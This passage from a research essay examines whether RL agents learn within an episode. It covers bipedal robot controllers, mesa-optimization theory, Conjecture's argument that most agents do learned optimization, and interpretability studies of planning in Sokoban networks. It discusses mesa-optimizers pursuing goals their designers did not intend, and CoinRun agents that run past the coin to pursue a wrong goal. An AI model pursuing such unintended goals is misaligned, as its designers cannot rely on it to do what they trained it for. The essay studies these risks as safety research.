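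Some controls labelled feedforward also receive information from earlier steps. In *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction* (2025), a network without recurrence performed worst, but it received the last 25 steps of observations. The comparison therefore tests how well different networks process a history, not whether a history is useful.

*LocoFormer* (2025) is a better candidate for in-episode adaptation. One policy controls various legged and wheeled robots, and the paper credits long contexts for its ability to adapt. Swapping the policy's memories between two kinds of robot would show how much it relies on what it has learned about the robot's body.

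Most of these robots collect evidence by doing their task. A walking robot senses the floor at every step, so it doesn't have to explore. *Poke and Strike* (2025) studies the harder case, in which a robot can identify an object's physical properties only through exploratory movements that differ from those of the task.

### Two walking robots that disagree

Two studies of two-legged robots reached opposite conclusions about memory. In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) trained ten LSTM and ten feedforward networks to control the robot Cassie under randomized physics, and another ten of each without randomization. The randomization changed 61 parameters in every episode, including the mass and damping of the joints and the pelvis's centre of mass.

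All ten LSTM networks trained with randomization kept the real robot walking for at least 40 seconds. When trained without randomization, the LSTM networks averaged 11.7 seconds and the feedforward networks 12.3. The feedforward networks trained with randomization made the robot shake so badly that the researchers stopped testing them on it to avoid damage. In a simulated test with ten sets of physical parameters, these feedforward networks kept the robot upright for 22.1 seconds on average, while the LSTM networks trained with randomization kept it upright for the full 40 seconds every time.

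Singh, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback*, preferred a plain feedforward network for the 105-kilogram humanoid HRP-5P. The real robot walked better with it than with a network that also received the three previous observations. With the history network, the robot stepped in place well, but its gait gradually deteriorated when it walked forward or turned. They suspect that differences between the simulation and the real robot accumulated over time. The history network's inputs covered only the past 75 milliseconds, so errors could build up in the robot's movement but not in a long-term memory. They never ran their LSTM on the robot because it might have been too slow for real-time control.

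One possible explanation is that HRP-5P needed only to be robust. A robot can handle varying physics by identifying the current parameters and adjusting to them, or by moving in a way that works whatever the parameters are. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) describes both approaches.

How much a robot gains from identifying its hidden parameters depends on how widely they vary. Suppose the best setting for its gait is an unknown θ, and using setting a gives a loss of (a − θ)². An agent without memory does best by choosing the mean of θ, and its expected loss is the variance of θ. If θ is uniformly distributed over a range of width w, this loss is w²/12. An agent that identifies θ avoids it from then on. Tripling the width of the range therefore multiplies the benefit of identification by nine, while in a narrow range the benefit is small. In a very wide range,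 there may be no single setting that keeps the robot upright.

Singh and colleagues explain the disagreement in much the same way. They varied the masses of the robot's parts by 5% and their centres of mass by 5 centimetres. For Cassie, joint masses varied by 30%, and the pelvis's centre of mass varied over a 31-centimetre range from front to back.

The decoding results of Siekmann and colleagues support this explanation. They trained a decoder network to estimate each parameter from the LSTM's hidden state. For most parameters, it did no better on LSTM networks trained with randomization than on those trained without it, which had never needed to identify anything. The exception was the front-to-back position of the pelvis's centre of mass, for which the average error was 1.77 millimetres with randomization and 2.99 without. The researchers suggest that the networks simply became robust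 to changes in joint mass and damping, but had to infer the centre of mass because its range was too wide for one way of walking. The comparison with networks trained without randomization also confirms that decoding a parameter is weak evidence without a suitable control.

The agent controlling HRP-5P also had less to infer. The robot's motors don't produce exactly the torque that the controller requests. Singh and colleagues simulated this error and added the measured motor torque to the observation, which made an important hidden quantity partly visible. The robot walked steadily when they trained a network on the error with this measurement, but its feet collided when they left the measurement out. The simulation also redrew the parameter behind the error every tenth of a second, so the agent had no fixed value to learn.

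The range of parameters can't fully explain the disagreement, though. On Cassie, the LSTM networks earned much more reward in simulation even without randomization, when there was no parameter to identify. Siekmann and colleagues believe these networks overfitted the simulator. The two robots and their sensors also differed. A better test would train recurrent and feedforward networks on the same robot while widening the range of one parameter, then swap the recurrent networks' memories between runs with different values of that parameter. If robustness explains the disagreement, the swap should have little effect when the range is narrow and make the robot misjudge its balance when the range is wide.

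## Whether such adaptation is learning, and whether it arises by default

Researchers can agree on what an agent does during an episode and still disagree about whether it is learning. They can also disagree about whether ordinary training produces such behaviour when nobody intends it. Some of this disagreement is about words, so it helps to separate four things an agent might be doing.

### Conditioning, remembering, learning and searching

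The two-door game contains three of them. An agent that follows the permanent sign in version A conditions on an observation. An agent that stores the vanishing sign in version C uses memory. An agent that opens a door in version B and uses the result to choose is doing inner learning, because it works out the task parameter from evidence.

The fourth, learned optimization, concerns how a network arrives at its choices. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer.

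This definition is about internal structure, not behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does no searching itself, although its designer did.

A player that uses win-stay, lose-shift in version B is doing about the simplest kind of inner learning. It changes its behaviour in response to evidence, but it doesn't compare plans or represent an objective.

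A Bayesian bandit player keeps a tally of wins and losses for each arm, which is inner learning, but whether it is also an optimizer depends on how it turns the tally into a choice. It might apply a stored rule that gives the best arm for every tally, or it might simulate the remaining pulls, add up the expected rewards and choose the arm with the higher total. Both methods lead to the same choices, but only the player that simulates is an optimizer.

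A planner that sees a whole maze and compares routes through it is also an optimizer, even though it remembers nothing and learns nothing about the maze as it moves.

| Player | Uses memory | Infers the task parameter from results | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the permanent sign (version A) | No | No | No |
| Stores the vanishing sign (version C) | Yes | No | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (version B) | Last choice and reward | Yes | No |
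| Bayesian bandit player with a stored rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bayesian bandit player that simulates future pulls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planner that sees the whole maze | No | No | Yes |

Inner learning and learned optimization can therefore occur separately, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

Neither boundary is sharp. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. A player that compares two estimated win rates and picks the higher one is arguably searching through two options. Some cases are clear, though. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a search. A model that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer.

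The word "learning" is similarly vague. In version B, the agent only has to find out which of two familiar tasks it faces, and some people would call this recognition rather than learning. Kirsch and colleagues' transformers went through a phase in which they could identify their training tasks from examples but couldn't learn new ones. Testing an agent on unfamiliar task parameters can distinguish these abilities, but this isn't possible in version B because it has only two possible parameters.

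### Three premises from neuroscience

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, propose that the brain has a system like *RL²*. In their theory, the chemical dopamine signals the difference between expected and actual reward, and this signal slowly adjusts the connections in a network centred on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The network's activity then comes to carry out a second, faster learning algorithm.

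The theory has three premises:

- The network is recurrent, and its inputs include its own actions and rewards.
- Reinforcement learning adjusts its weights.
- The environment poses a series of related tasks.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson describe these conditions as jointly sufficient to produce the second algorithm. Their simulations support the idea that this algorithm differs from the one that trained it. On bandit tasks with changing odds, the trained network again revised its estimates faster in volatile periods, as people do, and about 37% of its memory units tracked the volatility. The learning rates that described its choices were orders of magnitude larger than the training algorithm's 0.00005.

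But the third premise contains an extra assumption. Wang and Kurth-Nelson write that in such an environment the system is "thus required to engage in ongoing inference and behavioral adjustment". That is true of bandits, because the player can't see the odds, but not of every series of related tasks. Suppose we give the agent in version A a recurrent network, show it its last action and reward, and train it by reinforcement learning on both positions of the prize. All three premises hold, but the sign gives the agent all the information it needs.

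The three premises describe conditions under which inner learning can arise, but they don't guarantee it, even when the task requires inference. The VMPO agent in Alchemy met all three, yet it ignored most of the evidence that its own actions produced.

### Four ingredients and a permanent sign

The AI safety company Conjecture published a broader version of the claim. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) lists four ingredients for the kind of inner reinforcement learning found in *RL²*:

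1. The agent's observations correlate with reward.
2. Its observations correlate with its past actions.
3. It has a memory that persists through time.
4. It trains on a distribution of tasks.

The first two let the agent judge whether its actions have brought it closer to reward, and memory lets it refine that judgement over many steps. The distribution of tasks gives it a reason to work out which task it faces, since a fixed sequence of actions would be enough for a single unchanging task.

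Conjecture argues that ordinary training usually has all four. In most games and robotics environments, agents can see how their actions change their surroundings, and reward tends to come from states they can observe. Most capable agents will have memory because useful tasks tend to require it. Even a feedforward agent can store information in its surroundings, as Deverett and colleagues' agent did with its gaze.

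The conclusion is plausible for agents that work in the real world. A robot can't see the friction of a floor before stepping on it, and an assistant can't read its user's preferences from the first request. Training that varies these things enough will usually reward agents that find them out. However, that argument relies on hidden information, which isn't on the list.

Version A shows why the omission matters. Originally, the agent sees only the doors and the sign, so its observations don't depend on its actions. Adding its last choice and reward to the observation provides the first two ingredients. An LSTM provides the third, and the prize's two possible positions provide the fourth. But the agent can still earn all ten prizes by following the sign, so inner learning can't increase its reward.

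An agent with all four ingredients might still learn the fallback rule of switching doors after a loss, but training wouldn't reward it for that. Conjecture writes that the conditions "let" an agent learn an inner algorithm, but later in the post calls the result "pretty much inevitable in most interesting settings". Version A is consistent with the first claim, but the second needs a further condition.

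### One maze with random starts

Conjecture's case for the fourth ingredient depends on a broad definition of a task distribution. Even a single maze counts if the agent starts from a random position, since the agent must learn a policy that works from every start. Conjecture admits that this argument is somewhat pedantic, but if it is right, almost every training environment is varied enough to produce inner learning.

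Whether random starts require inference depends on what the agent can see. For example, a corridor might have five squares, with the goal in the middle and a wall at each end. The agent is equally likely to start on any of the other four squares, and its task is to reach the goal in as few moves as possible.

If the agent can see which square it is on, it moves right from the two left-hand squares and left from the two right-hand squares, and needs 1.5 moves on average. Its starting position is the first state of an MDP, and after the first move it no longer matters where the agent began.

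Now suppose all the squares look alike. An agent with a memory can go right twice and, if it hasn't reached the goal, go left twice, since it must have started on the right. This takes 2.75 moves on average. The best memoryless agent chooses left or right with equal probability before every move and takes 5 on average. The start is a hidden task parameter here, and not reaching the goal after two moves right is evidence about it.

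So random starts can give the agent a reason to infer its location, but only when it can't see where it is. A maze in which the agent sees its immediate surroundings is an intermediate case between the two corridors, because only some places look unique.

Conjecture also counts random variation in the agent itself. The network might begin each episode with a random hidden state, or choose its actions partly at random, so that it reaches the same square with different memories. But if the square is visible, the best action there doesn't depend on the agent's memory, so training rewards the agent for ignoring the variation.

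### A possible fifth ingredient

An obvious fix is to require that at least one decision-relevant parameter be hidden. Conjecture already assumes this in a mathematical footnote that refers to "latent (inaccessible) task parameters", but leaves it out of the list of ingredients.

A hidden task parameter leads an agent to learn to adapt only if two other conditions hold. Finding out the parameter must gain the agent more reward than it gives up in the process, or else the agent should take the safe door every time. The agent must also be unable to recall the answer from its weights, as it could if each wallpaper in the training set always went with the same winning door.

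With these qualifications, the fifth ingredient explains why training would produce inner learning. It isn't strictly necessary, because an agent may acquire a fallback rule without being rewarded for it. Chan and colleagues' transformers also learned to use examples when the labels were fixed. But anyone who argues that inner learning is the default has to explain why training would favour it, and the original four ingredients don't explain that on visible tasks.

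### A result that theory predicts

The bandit results may also be less surprising than the phrase "one learning algorithm produces another" suggests. In a POMDP, the best policy generally depends on history, so anyone could predict before training that a successful agent in version B would respond to its results. A network that plays bandits well could equally be described as a policy that uses its observations. It seems to have produced something special because programs that play bandits have long been known as learning algorithms.

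On this view, good play on a bandit is almost no evidence of mesa-optimization. A network that simulates future pulls and one that applies a stored rule can choose the same arms, so we can't tell them apart by their choices. The definition Hubinger and colleagues use leads to the same conclusion. They described the work of Duan and Wang as the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers, but that doesn't imply that anyone had found a search inside those agents.

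The objection is right about internal search, but it is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the experiments altogether. POMDP theory describes the best policy but doesn't predict whether training will find it. Even with the best settings, fewer than half of Wang and colleagues' training runs on the Harlow task produced agents that solved it. We can therefore learn something about training from a successful run that we couldn't have calculated from the task.

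### What the trained networks compute

Good behaviour can rule out some explanations simpler than search, but it can't prove that a network searches. For example, a network that matches the best possible player on bandits with uncertain payouts must keep more information than the win-stay, lose-shift rule does.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, made this comparison on tasks small enough to solve exactly. They trained ten LSTM networks for each of ten prediction tasks and four kinds of two-armed bandit, with 20 steps per episode. In the prediction tasks, the network gave probabilities for the next observation, such as the outcome of a biased coin or die.

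The trained networks' predictions nearly matched those of the ideal Bayesian predictor, and their rewards on the bandit tasks were nearly optimal. Mikulik and colleagues compared rewards instead of choices on the bandit tasks because several policies can be equally good. Separate training runs differed early on but converged on nearly the same behaviour. In some examples, the networks continued to behave well for 30 steps, longer than any episode in training.

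They then compared what happens inside the two kinds of player. The Bayesian player's internal state is a sufficient statistic, such as the wins and losses on each arm. The LSTM's state is a long list of activations. The comparison had four steps:

1. Give both players the same sequence of inputs. For bandits, the trained network's own actions and rewards supplied the sequence.
2. Reduce the LSTM's activations to a few numbers that capture most of their variation.
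3. Train a small network to translate the Bayesian player's states into the LSTM's states, and another to translate in the opposite direction.
4. Check how closely the translated states match the real ones, and whether they lead to the same predictions or equally good actions.

If the translation works in both directions, each player can approximately stand in for the other. This test is stricter than decoding the task parameter from the hidden state, because the translated state must also produce the right output. Mikulik and colleagues found close matches in most tasks and concluded that the two players perform similar computations.

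In a control by Mikulik and colleagues, the translated states often matched the real ones about as well when the LSTM had not been trained at all. They suspect that even a random recurrent network retains traces of its past inputs, from which a good translator can reconstruct the tally. A close match between states is therefore weak evidence on its own. The outputs are stronger evidence, since an untrained network would not be expected to turn those traces into good predictions. Taking their comparisons together, they report that untrained networks do not have the computational structure of a Bayesian player.

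These results are good evidence that the networks did more than follow a crude rule of thumb. They are also evidence that "inner learning" involves more than reacting to the latest reward. But they come from small tasks, and on Duan and colleagues' bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the trained agent fell clearly short of the Gittins index.

The results also leave open whether the network searches through possible future pulls. In a two-armed bandit with 20 pulls, there are 8,855 tallies at which the player has to choose an arm. A network could learn a smooth rule that covers them all without simulating any future pulls. Playing well requires both keeping the right statistics and using them to choose an arm, and the Bayesian player in this comparison chose using Gittins indices calculated in advance. Showing that a network searches requires evidence about how it uses its statistics. Researchers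 have looked for this kind of evidence in agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### From beliefs to plans

Conjecture accepts that inner reinforcement learning and planning are different, and considers planning the greater danger. Its main argument that one may lead to the other starts from a formula that it takes from Ortega and colleagues. For a history h and possible tasks θ, the formula gives the probability of each action a as

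P(a | h) = Σ_θ P(a | θ, h) P(θ | h)

The first factor on the right describes the best action if the task is θ, and the second is the agent's belief that the task is θ. One conjecture is that a network might approximate the sum with something like a planning algorithm, by considering a few likely tasks, working out the consequences of different actions in each, and choosing the action that does best across those tasks.

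The formula doesn't require this. Conjecture notes that a network might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole sum at once. In version B, for example, the formula amounts to "toss a coin, then open the door that wins", which a network can follow without predicting any consequences. If the task is visible, the belief puts all its weight on one θ, so the sum has a single term.

The formula also differs from the policy that earns the most reward. Suppose version B has the third door that always gives 0.96. If the agent knew where the prize was, it would never open this safe door, so P(a | θ, h) is zero for that door whatever θ is. An agent following the formula therefore tries the left or the right door first and earns 9.5 on average over ten attempts, while always taking the safe door earns 9.6. An agent might learn to average the best actions for each possible task by copying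 players who know the answer. An agent trained on reward has to find the action with the best average result, including the later reward it can earn from what it learns.

Working that out involves looking ahead, which either the training algorithm or the network can do. The training algorithm can try many policies and leave the network with a rule such as "take the safe door", or the network can compare the options afresh in each episode. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to make the second outcome more likely, because it gives a network more time to compute and lets it store intermediate results.

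They also give an example with only one task and no hidden parameter. Suppose training favours short programs, and the task is to output a path through one long, complicated maze. A list of every turn would be long, but a general procedure for finding paths is fairly short, so training might produce a network that searches for a route.

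## Keeping training tasks visible to limit learned optimization

If hidden tasks reward an agent for learning during an episode, a designer who doesn't want such an agent could show it everything that varies between tasks. As a safety proposal, the argument would be:

1. An agent trained on visible tasks gains no reward by learning within an episode.
2. Training is unlikely to produce an ability that it doesn't reward.
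3. Learning within an episode is one of the main routes to learned optimization, and so to goals that the designers didn't intend.
4. Designers can fully specify useful work at the start, so an agent that can't adapt is still useful.

Nobody appears to have defended this proposal at length. The most similar proposal is "task restriction", which Hubinger and colleagues discuss briefly. They suggest that narrow training tasks might make learned optimization less likely, and that many specialized AI services could together do the work of one general system. But their reason for restricting tasks has little to do with what the agent can see.

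### Restricted tasks and visible tasks

Hubinger and colleagues start from the idea that finding good behaviour takes a certain amount of optimization, which the training algorithm and the trained network can divide between them. In their simplified model, training settles on the x that maximizes

(P − f(x))/N + x

Here P is the total optimization that training can supply, x is the amount the network does for itself on each task, and f(x) is the amount training uses to produce a network that can do this. N is the number of task variants, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has to divide its remaining optimization among all N variants, while the network can apply all of x to the one it faces.

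For example, let P be 100 and f(x) be x². The best x is then N/2, up to a maximum of 10. With two variants, the network itself does 1 unit of optimization. With ten it does 5, and with twenty or more, training uses all of P to build a network that optimizes.

The model includes the number of variants but not whether the agent can see which one it faces. A designer who trains an agent on a million different, fully visible puzzles follows the visibility proposal but does the opposite of task restriction. In Version B of the two-door game, the agent can't see which variant it faces, but there are only two, so the task is very restricted.

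The paper's other conditions for learned optimization don't mention hidden information either:

| Feature of training | Expected effect on learned optimization | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure towards short programs | More likely | A search procedure can be shorter than a list of answers |
| Tasks that involve predicting people | More likely | People optimize, and a network that models them could reuse the same machinery |
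| A network with memory | More likely | The network can spread a long calculation over many steps |
| A penalty on computing time | Less likely | The network does better with rules that training has worked out in advance |
| Built-in search, such as a tree search | Less likely | The network gains less from a search of its own |

These expectations are theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues deliberately offered no experiments. They also point out that training proceeds by small improvements, so it may never find a useful search procedure if the procedure helps only once most of it is in place.

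### Networks that can already adapt

The few-shot experiments, in which networks often ignored examples they didn't need, give some support to the second premise, that training rarely produces what it doesn't reward. The premise doesn't cover abilities that a network had before this training began.

Many current agents start as language models, and text prediction has many hidden parameters, such as who wrote a document, what it is for and which conventions it follows. The opening words seldom settle these, so a model that infers them from the text so far will predict the rest better. Pretraining therefore rewards learning in context. Training the model only on visible tasks afterward neither rewards using this ability nor penalizes keeping it.

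A designer couldn't count on the ability fading, because reliance on context faded in only some cases in the transformer experiments. A more reliable remedy is to give the model only the current observation and no record of earlier steps, which prevents it from learning from its results. This remedy works by restricting memory, so it would work whether the training tasks were visible or hidden.

The proposal is therefore more plausible for networks trained from scratch, such as robot controllers. Even then, an agent might learn a fallback rule that never increases its reward in training. It might also train on so many levels that it sometimes misreads what it sees and gets more reward by correcting itself.

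### Planning on a fully visible board

According to the third premise, learning within an episode is a main route to learned optimization. The best evidence against relying on this premise comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The whole board is always in view and the rules never change, so the agent has no hidden task parameter to infer.

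In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 900,000 Sokoban levels by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a model of the game or a search algorithm. Their best network, DRC, is recurrent, and its memory is laid out like the board, with a set of activations for each square. It runs several rounds of computation before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels.

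Agents did nearly as well without memory, as one would expect from the theorem about visible tasks. A feedforward network solved 96% of the levels. The researchers also trained a small version of DRC whose memory they wiped at every step, and it still solved around 95% of the easier levels.

But the theorem assumes that a policy can calculate the best move however long that takes. A real network has a fixed amount of computation per move, and memory lets it continue an unfinished calculation on the next move. When Guez and colleagues made trained DRC networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, the networks solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The board didn't change during those steps, so the networks gained no new information about the level, only more time to compute.

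The first premise must therefore be narrower. On a visible task, an agent gains nothing by inferring the task parameter, but it may gain from remembering its own calculations. This matters for the proposal because Hubinger and colleagues expect more time to calculate, among other things, to favour search.

DRC networks learn to take extra time without being made to. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that their network sometimes walked in circles before making a move it couldn't undo, even though every step slightly reduced its reward. Its plan, as far as they could read it from its activations, changed 60% faster during these detours than at other times.

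### Reading and changing the plans

In 2023, Conjecture cited the Sokoban results of Guez and colleagues as a sign that larger agents with inner learning would also learn to plan. It called this evidence weak because it came only from behaviour, and asked for studies of what such networks compute. Several have since appeared, and they support the claim that DRC plans. But because Sokoban is fully visible, they also show that agents can learn to plan without hidden tasks.

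Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear classifiers to predict, from the network's activations at each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They did far better than classifiers given only the board. Their combined predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. During extra thinking time, these routes came closer to what the agent later did.

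To check that the network uses this information, the researchers also changed the activations. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the classifier's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. Depending on which layer they changed, the long route was used in 90% to 99% of levels when the routes were for the agent itself, and in 56% to 81% when they were for a box. With random patterns of similar size, it was used in at most 34%.

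Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Their classifier predicted the direction of box moves with over 90% accuracy up to 50 steps ahead. Changing the activations redirected a box as intended in 49% of cases, or 82.5% if any of the three other directions counted as a success. Changes that would have got a box stuck seemed less likely to work.

A later study removed the need for classifiers. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual parts of the network's memory, which they call path channels, each stand for a direction of movement. A high value at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in that direction. The network builds a plan in roughly four stages:

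1. It marks a few likely moves next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. It extends these into paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Where a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another path can form.
4. Where paths conflict, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

To test whether the plans depend on memory, the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

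An agent trained entirely on visible levels can therefore depend heavily on its memory, which it uses to hold a plan rather than to learn about the level. Keeping everything visible does not guarantee a simple reactive agent.

### Planning, search and objectives

It is less clear that these networks are optimizers as Hubinger and colleagues define them, since an optimizer must search using an objective that it represents internally. Bush and colleagues describe examples in which the network appears to form a plan, detect that it won't work and replace it, and they compare the process to a search from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that their network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value, after looking for a stored value for each plan and not finding one.

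The mechanism described in 2025 lies somewhere between these accounts. Competing paths suppress one another, but the strength of an activation isn't obviously an estimate of how good a plan is. There is strong evidence for plans that control behaviour, but much weaker evidence for a represented objective.

Removing the network's memory may not prevent planning either. Bush and colleagues applied their method to a feedforward network with 24 blocks of layers. Predictions of box moves improved up to about the tenth block, and predictions of the agent's own moves improved up to about the sixteenth, as if the network computed its plan block by block within a single move. Bush and colleagues call these results preliminary. If the results hold up, a deep enough network can plan without a hidden task or memory.

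All of this work uses small networks on small grids, and DRC's memory matches the layout of the board, which probably makes this kind of planning easier to learn. But the proposal depends on visible tasks not producing learned optimization, and results from a puzzle that rewards looking ahead are enough to cast doubt on that.

### Wrong goals on visible levels

An agent can also pursue an unintended goal without planning. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin in new levels, the agents tended to run past it to the end. The agents could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, so they had kept their skills while pursuing the wrong goal.

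A reactive rule such as "go right and avoid whatever is in the way" is enough to produce this behaviour. The coin was on the screen when the agents passed it, so hidden information isn't needed to explain what they did. The problem was that reaching the coin and reaching the end always earned the same reward in training.

Hubinger and colleagues had described the same problem with an imaginary maze in which every door is red. An agent rewarded for reaching doors could learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behaviour in training would not show which it had learned. The designer has to vary the colour independently of the door, and making the colour easier to see would not help. The designers of CoinRun could similarly put the coin in different places.

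This remedy conflicts with task restriction. More varied levels make it harder for an agent to learn the wrong goal, but in the model of Hubinger and colleagues they also increase the benefit of optimization within the network. Their proposed penalty on computing time should discourage search, but it also favours simple stand-ins for the intended goal, because working out what really leads to reward takes time.

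### When the display is wrong or incomplete

The fourth premise, that designers can specify useful work at the start, holds for some jobs. For example, a sorting machine can receive the size and weight of every parcel. The premise fails when nobody knows the relevant facts in advance. An agent without a memory can then perform much worse than one with a memory, as happened on OpenAI's robot hand.

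Designers can reduce this drawback by measuring more, as Singh and colleagues did with the motor torque of the humanoid HRP-5P. They can also train a separate network to estimate the hidden parameter and give its estimate to a reactive policy, as Humplik and colleagues did. Part of the system still learns during the episode, but engineers know what quantity it should estimate and can compare its output with the true value in simulation.

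Any such display will sometimes be wrong. If the errors also occur in training, the agent is rewarded for noticing them, which is the incentive the designer wanted to remove. If they occur only after training, the agent has no reason to learn to notice them.

Suppose the sign in the two-door game is right in 99% of episodes and each episode has 100 attempts. An agent that always trusts the sign succeeds 99 times per episode on average, while one that switches doors after a failure succeeds 99.99 times. Always trusting the sign lowers the average by only about 1%, but the extra failures all occur in the one episode in a hundred where the agent opens the wrong door 100 times. A simple hand-written monitor that stops the machine after three failures might be good enough in a factory, but it would be a poor solution for a robot that has to keep its balance.

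### A narrower claim, and an experiment

These objections limit the claim to one kind of behaviour in one kind of system. A network trained from scratch that can read every decision-relevant parameter at every step should be less likely to learn to infer those parameters than the same network trained with them hidden. This could make an agent easier to test, because its behaviour would depend less on what had happened earlier in the episode. It would not stop the agent from planning or from learning the wrong goal.

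Researchers could test both the narrower claim and the original proposal with a modified Sokoban. Each level would have two red boxes, two blue boxes, and two targets of each colour. Boxes would belong on targets of their own colour in half of the episodes and of the other colour in the rest. The rule would stay the same for ten levels in a row, and the network would keep its memory throughout.

One group of DRC networks would see a marker in the corner that always showed the rule, while the other would see a blank corner. Everything else would be identical, including the levels, the length of training and the previous reward as an input. To avoid leaking the rule, the environment would have to show boxes on right and wrong targets identically and end the level once all four boxes were on targets of either kind. It should also pick the rule at random for each episode, so that no network could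 memorize which levels went with which rule.

A network that plays well but never infers the hidden rule would fail about five levels in ten. One that infers the rule from the first reward would fail one at most. Blanking the corner would be a poor test for the networks trained with the marker, because they would never have seen it blank. A better test would show them a marker for the wrong rule. A network that only follows the marker would then fail all ten levels, while one that also learns from its rewards would recover after the first.

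The researchers could then use existing methods for Sokoban to read and alter the networks' plans in both groups. They should compare networks that solve the same number of levels when the rule is known, since a network that plays badly may also plan badly. Each group would need several training runs, because runs with the same settings can differ in whether the agent learns to adapt.

If the networks trained with the marker adapted less but planned just as much, the narrower claim would be right and visibility would be a poor defence against learned optimization. This is the most likely result, given what DRC already does on ordinary levels. If they also planned less, learning within an episode would seem more likely to lead to planning than the present evidence suggests. If they recovered from a false marker as well as the other group, the premise that training rarely produces what it doesn't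 reward would fail in this case, even for networks trained from scratch.
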